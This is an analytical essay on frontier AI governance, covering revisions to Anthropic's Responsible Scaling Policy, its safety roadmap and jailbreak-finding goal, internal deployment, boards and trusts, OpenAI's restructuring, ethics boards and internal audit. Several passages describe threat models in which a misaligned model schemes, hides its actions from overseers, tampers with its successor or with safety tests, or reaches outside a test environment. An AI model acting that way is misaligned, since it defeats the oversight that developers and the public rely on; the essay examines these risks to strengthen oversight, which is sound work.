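Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it completely in February 2026 as version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

Anthropic's rewritten policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It sets out both for four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry is wider for more serious dangers.

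| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current protections, such as filters, vetting of trusted users and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
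| A model replaces the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against the ablest attackers |
| AI automates research or dramatically speeds it up | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published findings | Proof against state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, and strong evidence that the models have no dangerous goals |

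For the automation threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on using its models. Anthropic itself plans to log critical work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, but it does not promise to apply the recommended controls to its own chief executive. Logging could reveal that an executive had misused a model, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the misuse.

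### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

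The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring it could force expensive safeguards or a pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the change. They argue that a company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to high risk will not cause the public outcry that breaking a promise to pause would have. They add that a pause would have shown governments that the company thought the danger was serious. And because other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, those developers could now weaken their own promises without copying the new version's transparency.

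Williams and Freund concede, though, that the old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers took the pause to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they conclude that it is better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would break.

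The conclusion is reasonable, but the old exception had some value. To use its second version, Anthropic would have had to argue that a rival was behaving dangerously and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. Under the new policy, the company starts with a lower level of protection and raises it if others raise theirs, so it no longer has to announce that it is lowering its protections. Some of the old duty survives in the special case above, where Anthropic must get the board's approval and describe its efforts to secure regulation.

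OpenAI had a similar exception by April 2025. It could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Williams and Freund also argued that a company that sees the problem this way should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessment, auditing, outside evaluators based inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic could have promised more on its own still stands. They suggested minimum staffing for safety goals and a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability, neither of which would make the company fall behind its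 competitors.

The November delay also limits the collective-action argument to long pauses. Anthropic took the six-week delay alone, even though Amodei called that length "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a company couldn't promise short pauses.

### Promises that depend on rivals

To fill part of the gap, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors. The commitments use the term "highly capable" for a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

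- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of protection.
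- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The conditions don't cover the situation that most people worry about, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that situation, the first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. The third still applies, but it doesn't require any delay. Amodei's own description of companies a few months apart suggests that the first commitment will rarely apply.

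Anthropic would also need to know what its rivals are about to build and how well they protect it, which they keep secret. It admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. When the evidence is unclear, the policy requires neither delay. It still leaves Anthropic free to pause in any other circumstances, which the company made explicit in version 3.1 after readers found the wording unclear.

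### Goals on a public roadmap

The new policy's other substitute for firm promises is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security, alignment, safeguards and policy goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress on them. It does not call the goals hard commitments, but hopes that publishing them will push several departments to finish work that commercial priorities would otherwise delay. It also promises to try not to lower a goal just because the company is about to miss it.

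One of the goals Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

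This goal was demanding, and its test could have failed. Others were easier, such as Anthropic's goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could meet simply by starting them. Anthropic had met that goal by April 2026 and then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. The company chose both the demanding goal and the easier one, and judged the results itself.

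The Roadmap's October edition also includes a plan to produce, by 15 January 2027, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The reasoning is that rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough if research moves too fast.

### A decision point for internal use

A company's staff often get a model before anyone else does, and often with fewer restrictions. They may let it write code, run experiments and help train the next model. If it has goals that nobody intended, it could tamper with its successor or with the tests meant to detect such goals. A review just before public launch would come too late to prevent this, and the model might already have corrupted the evidence used in that review.

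Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry about two outcomes. In one, a company uses a misaligned model to automate its research, and people lose control of a process moving too fast for them to follow. In the other, a small group inside the company gains enormous power from models that nobody outside knows about. They point out that other industries follow strict rules for handling dangerous things long before they have a product to sell, as laboratories do with pathogens.

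Stix and colleagues propose extending a company's safety framework to internal use. Before staff begin to use a model widely, the company would test it for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, which means hiding what it is doing from the people in charge. The company would then choose controls and monitoring based on the results. A written usage policy would define who may use the model and for what. They also propose an oversight structure to review these decisions, some disclosure to outsiders, and emergency plans made with governments.

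This amounts to a second release procedure, one that covers use by employees. The usage policy may be the most useful part, because access inside a company tends to grow one exception at a time, and each exception looks too small for a formal decision. The drawback is that the procedure can delay researchers, who need to use a model to learn what is wrong with it. A sensible rule would let a small group study the model immediately while keeping the model away from important systems until the tests are done.

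Companies have begun to review their internal deployments of models. Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review of models before internal deployment. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. Staff may therefore have used the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

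Anthropic's newest measure, as Lotz describes it, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This is an experiment, and Amodei calls it a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks is enough for a serious set of tests if the testers and computing power are ready on the first day, but the wait will do little if the research starts on day 15 regardless of the results.

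### Strategy and the power to pause

A company that reviews one model at a time can approve every step of a race that it should never have joined. It therefore also needs someone to decide its overall strategy and a point at which to change it.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". The company tries to show that careful practices are possible, then uses competition for staff, customers and good press to get other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though the policy does not assign anyone to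 make that judgment.

Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out an informal plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, and is more definite about when to change course. At first, Magma builds more capable models aggressively to stay relevant, and puts most of its safety effort into raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing for extreme security. Its priorities change once AI meaningfully speeds up Magma's research. Clymer gives Magma three acceptable ways to finish: handing the work over to AIs it has good reason to trust, joining a long coordinated pause, or deliberately giving up its place at the frontier.

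The last of these is rare in corporate plans, and it addresses a weakness in the race argument. A company that stays in the race because it is more careful than its rivals should be able to describe what it would do if that stopped being true. Clymer's plan is weakest in its early phase. Every company can agree to scale aggressively now and be careful later, but the people who have to decide when to start being careful will have spent years being rewarded for speed.

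A company would do well to adopt a pause protocol before it needs one. This is a written rule that sets out who may stop training or use of a model, what evidence they need, what staff do during the pause, and who can restart the work. It makes sense for more people to be able to stop a model than to restart it. An engineer who sees a model reach outside its test environment should be able to halt the run within minutes, because a short false alarm does little harm. Restarting can wait for approval from a senior group that includes someone with no stake in the schedule. The board should decide on a pause of several months, since it could threaten the company's finances.

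Companies' published rules deal mainly with the evidence for these decisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development of a model at the most dangerous capability level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's officer and its chief executive can order a pause at any time, but they also decide whether to end it.

Amodei has suggested moving part of the power over these decisions outside AI companies. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but prefers rules that block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, because such rules would reward companies for building safer technology. New legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. This would also ease the collective action problem, because rivals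 would have to stop too.

### Promises a company can rewrite

Until then, companies set the rules they have to follow and can change them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. Most of the changes had a reasonable explanation, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless. But three episodes show how a rule can stop constraining a company just as it starts to matter.

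In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal danger, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It also doubled the interval between tests.

In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company argued in the changelog that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the relevant risks. Even if that is right, Anthropic changed the standard only eight days before announcing that the new security was in place.

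The third episode concerns the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026 and revised again on 8 July. One way for the company to reach this threshold is for AI to double the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. The July revision made the threshold harder to reach, because a constant or slowing pace would not count even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic made this change because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of that.

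METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after that revision. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts METR's calculation that the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. When the figure is this close to the threshold, small choices about definitions can decide whether it counts as crossed.

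On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement. The day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that that model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count expected as well as observed progress.

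This disclosure supports Anthropic's point about incentives, since the company might have found reasons to delay it under the old policy. But it was easier to make partly because it had fewer consequences, mainly the security research, logging and reporting in Anthropic's own plan. The company's recommendations for the rest of the industry did not become requirements.

Some things do discourage Anthropic from rewriting the policy. The board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version with a list of what changed. Anyone can therefore compare versions, as Williams and Freund did, and criticism could damage the reputation for safety that Anthropic relies on to recruit. But Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so critics can object only after the decision has been made.

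California's law constrains developers less than it seems to, because they can amend their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

An advance commitment binds a company only if someone else can hold the company to the existing terms when it wants to change them. A legislature can do this, as can a trust with a veto over changes or an outsider with a contractual right to object. A notice period would be an easier first step. If any weakening of the policy took effect only after 90 days, a company could still change the policy, but not in time for a launch that same week.

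## How boards and trusts oversee management

Inside a company, the directors are best placed to hold managers to a promise, because they can replace the managers. A trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors, and a charitable foundation can replace all of OpenAI's. Both arrangements are meant to stop investors from filling the board with people who put profit first.

### What a board can do

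A board's most important power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In a Delaware corporation, a majority of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive at any time without giving a reason. But dismissal is drastic, and few boards would use it over one disputed test result.

Delaware law also lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and go to court if the company refuses. That right should cover raw test results and incident logs, but directors can only ask for records they know exist.

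A board can approve or block a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all leave the initial decision to management, so directors who want a board vote before each major launch have to pass a rule requiring one.

The board also sets executives' pay. If bonuses depend on revenue and launch dates, the board is rewarding speed, regardless of its safety policy. It could instead hold back part of a bonus until an independent reviewer has confirmed that the safeguards work, and reclaim the money if managers hid a failed test.

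To use these powers well, directors need to be independent of the managers they judge and know enough to question a test report. They also need time, which people with other full-time jobs have little of, and reports from risk staff and internal auditors that managers have not edited.

### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. Courts rarely question a decision if the directors met both duties. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a director who approves a launch after reading a report with little detail runs little personal risk.

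Directors' duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in 1996 in a case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. Stockholders seldom win such cases. But in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

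A frontier developer's board could face a similar claim if it received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities. But the duty protects the public only weakly. Courts ask whether directors made a good-faith effort, not whether the company's tests were adequate. Stockholders bring these cases over harm to the company, so danger to everyone else matters only to the extent that it harms the company.

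Directors of public benefit corporations also have a duty to balance profit against other interests. Directors owe all these duties to the company and its stockholders, no matter who elected them, so a director elected by a trust can't simply follow the trust's instructions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit controlled the business at the time, and its directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

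The directors gave staff and investors no example of the lack of candour they had alleged. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included the first interim chief executive and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

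The board had the legal right to run OpenAI, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them. If the directors had won the dispute, they might have been left running a company with few employees.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but the episode did not clearly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. A board that had documented a hazard and was willing to explain its decision might have kept the support of more staff. It would also have needed an interim chief executive who was prepared to stay, and some idea of what the company's largest partner would do.

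### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the new company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

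- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require stronger safeguards and can halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
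- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The rule about the mission is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors only to balance interests. The committee's power to halt a release is also unusual because its members are outside management. Its chair at the time of the restructuring, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and can understand a test report without help.

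The arrangement's main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they had to supervise themselves. Two directors without a company seat can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the others. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the restructuring, and a long delay that lowered the company's value would leave less money for the Foundation's charitable work.

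The committee can use its veto only if it knows about a problem, and even OpenAI's engineers were slow to recognise the problems in the 2026 incidents.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that even in a public benefit corporation, directors answer to stockholders and not to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with five seats. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

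Anthropic's board chose the original trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors, serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees. The short terms make it easy to drop a weak trustee, but a trustee who annoys the others can also be gone within a year.

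The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

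Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop such actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Most likely, the trust can block a decision only by persuading or replacing the directors it elects. The advance warning matters because both take time.

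The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share grew over time to a majority. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, as loops describes. The trust was entitled to fill four, common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust filled the last of its seats in April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

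The trust's most basic job is to fill seats, but it left that board seat empty for months. During that time, the trust's directors no longer had a majority. They had three of six votes, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. To delay a model against Dario Amodei's wishes, they would have needed to win over Daniela Amodei or Razavi.

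### Who can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders can make a change by agreement. The trustees and directors could also do so before the trust could elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees, and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power.

Anthropic called the stockholders' power a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. A failsafe is reasonable because the trustees elect one another and could otherwise become incompetent with no one able to remove them. But stockholders could also use it against good trustees. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trust. In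 October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose.

The public cannot enforce the trust either. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce it in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain both the company and these stockholders.

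### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In the filing for the sale, Anthropic kept the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of directors and added a second source of control, a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

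The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that these stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The main exception is when the founders deadlock, because their share then follows the public's votes. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold mostly non-voting stock, and employees hold a class with votes on only a few matters.

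This protects Anthropic from an investor who buys up shares and demands faster launches. It does less to protect the trust from Anthropic's own leaders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the directors without having any votes. If he is right, Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to win a similar dispute.

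Many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might defend its mission against trustees who neglected it. But they also own stock, and they work for the people whose judgement the trust is supposed to check.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. For now, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, so a senior manager helps choose candidates for the board that supervises management.

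The board has a safety and risk committee, which the White House accord also calls for. In late October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic noted when announcing his appointment. That experience is good preparation for deciding whether evidence justifies a release, but he also runs Novartis full-time, and neither member is an AI researcher.

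The trustees have a similar gap. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The four in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. These trustees are well qualified to notice managers who mislead them, but they may struggle to judge a technical argument that a model is safe. They could use their right to request resources to hire a technical adviser whom Anthropic's managers can't dismiss.

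### Alphabet and Meta

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have no trust or foundation above the board. Stockholders elect all the directors, as in other listed companies, but the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet.

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them, so in any serious dispute they are closer to advisers. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not have that power, but Alphabet's board oversees a huge advertising and cloud business, and a frontier model is only one of many things it has to watch.

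Such share structures are spreading. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A founder with a voting majority can take time over safety or ignore it, and other stockholders can do little either way. They also cannot rely on a stated mission. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding.

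| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation | Stockholders, with founders holding most votes |
| Who can stop a release that management wants | The board | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board |
| Financial interest of those who control the board | None for trustees, large for founders | Large stake owned by the Foundation | Large for founders |
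| Main weakness | Founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust | The same people sit on both boards | Founders can replace directors who resist them |

### Advisory ethics boards

A company can also invite outsiders to advise it without letting them choose directors. Schuett and two co-authors call such a group an ethics board and break its design into five choices.

An ethics board can advise directors on strategy, such as whether to take money from an investor who cares mainly about profit. It can also review releases, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret the company's principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. How useful each duty is depends on what the company already has. Checking how the company manages risk, for instance, adds little if internal auditors already do it.

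An AI developer's ethics board can be part of the company or a separate organisation that has a contract with it. The company can also sign contracts directly with individual members. A separate organisation is harder for the company to pressure, but the company has to trust it with secrets and may be able to end the contract.

Board and trust members need to understand both the technology and the harm it could do, and few people know enough about both. Schuett and co-authors doubt that part-time members could review a company's risk management properly, because the work takes so long.

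A company that sets up an oversight board has to decide how the board's members vote and whether the company must obey the result. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, can make binding rulings. A binding ruling on a frontier model could cost a company far more than restoring a deleted post, which helps explain why companies prefer boards that only advise.

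An ethics board needs staff, money and information. Meta initially put $130 million into a separate trust to fund the Oversight Board, so Meta's managers could not cut the board's budget the month after an unwelcome ruling.

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Some of the members it chose drew strong objections, and Google closed the council a week later, before it could give useful advice.

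Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The resignations led Axon to pause the project within days. The members had no formal power to order a pause, and they could resign only once. Axon's next ethics council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

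An advisory group can still be useful if managers want its advice and ask for it early enough. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Axon's advisory board would have been stronger if the company had been required to get the board's written opinion before announcing a product, even with no duty to follow it.

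### Whether oversight survives commercial pressure

Many critics expect boards and trusts to give way when safety becomes expensive. A frontier developer needs money, chips and talented staff, and whoever supplies these can pressure the board without holding any votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If directors delay an important model, the company might therefore lose some of the money it needs to survive the delay. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12%, but an ownership cap does not limit the influence that comes from supplying what the company needs.

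*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the post by Stein-Perlman, argued more generally that few boards are very effective and outsiders can rarely tell which ones are, so outsiders should expect mediocrity until they see a lot of evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible starting point for Anthropic's trust, which is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release that management wanted.

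Anthropic replies that safety and profit seldom conflict in daily business, and that the trust is there for extreme events. If so, even an effective trust would rarely intervene, so a lack of interventions doesn't show whether it works. A board can also influence managers without ever voting against them, because managers may drop a plan they expect the board to reject, but outsiders can't see that happen.

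The founders' majority answers part of the criticism better, since public stockholders can't vote out directors for being cautious. But a falling share price would still put pressure on employees who own stock and on a company that will need to raise more money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to increase the strain on the whole structure.

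If Anthropic's board wanted to act, the staff and Google would probably be bigger obstacles than the law. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, has said that OpenAI's crisis could never happen at Anthropic, partly because directors elected by the trust also owe duties to stockholders. This may reassure investors, but it worries people who want the board to be able to act. He probably overstates how much the law limits the directors of a public benefit corporation. Directors who consulted experts, considered the cost to stockholders and recorded their reasons would have a strong defence in court, especially after the Delaware ruling of July 2026.

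Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, writes that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Some of that machinery belongs in commercial contracts. A developer could negotiate a clause that extends the deadline for any revenue target when its board orders a safety delay. Partners would charge for that clause, and from the price the board would know in advance roughly how much a pause would cost.

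## How internal auditors and outside assessors check the controls

A board gets most of its information about the company from managers. Internal auditors and outside assessors give it another source by looking for evidence that the company's controls exist and work. Internal auditors are usually employees but report to the board, while outside assessors work for a separate organisation.

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people use "internal audit" in two ways. If a research manager asks a colleague to test a model's safeguards, people may call the result an internal audit because staff did the work. In corporate governance, internal audit is a permanent function, independent of senior management, that evaluates how well the company manages risk. The distinction matters most when the result is bad, because the colleague reports to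 the research manager while the auditor reports to the board.

### From plan to follow-up

Internal auditors can't check everything, so they start with the failures that would do the most damage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts a risk-based method that other industries use. Under this method, auditors learn how the company works and what it has promised, then identify its main risks and rate them. At a frontier developer, they would probably rate the theft of an unreleased model well above mistakes in travel expenses.

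The auditors then list everything they could audit, which the profession calls the audit universe. The list might include the tests for biological weapons skills, the storage of the model weights, the monitoring of AI agents, and the meeting that approves releases. Compiling the list can be useful in itself because it can reveal things that probably nobody was checking, such as a computing cluster that a research team set up on its own.

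From this list, the chief audit executive proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The plan sets out which areas the auditors will review, how often, and why. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Managers can suggest topics, but they shouldn't be able to remove one, because they could then keep auditors away from a weak control.

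During fieldwork, the auditors interview staff, read records and test the control to find out whether it would work if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it. They then report to the board what is wrong, how serious it is, and what the responsible managers have agreed to do and by when. After that date, the auditors return and test the control again. If they skip this step, the same problem can appear in every year's report.

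### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett argues that AI developers should adopt a practice that other industries already use before inventing new ones. He describes several problems that make frontier AI hard to govern. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, and developers may not notice them. Stopping a deployed model from causing harm is difficult, and models can spread quickly. The risks are hard to assess, and developers did not seem to follow the best practices of other industries.

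Schuett expects internal audit to find ineffective risk management practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. If a model is stolen, internal auditors can check who was able to copy it but can't retrieve it.

The evidence is better for internal audit than for the three lines model as a whole. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, lower perceived risk, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Another study found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Most of these findings are only correlations, though, and none of the studies covers frontier AI developers.

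Schuett gives three limits of internal audits. They add friction, because engineers have to stop and answer questions. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance if they control the auditors' pay or promotions. And the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. The board can reduce the risk of capture by setting the chief audit executive's pay and budget itself.

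### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels. A model-level audit checks what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access rules, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether the company follows its own framework.

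| Level | Cost | Friction with development | How fast the findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High, because it needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High, because it can hold up a release | Fast, as people find new ways around safeguards |
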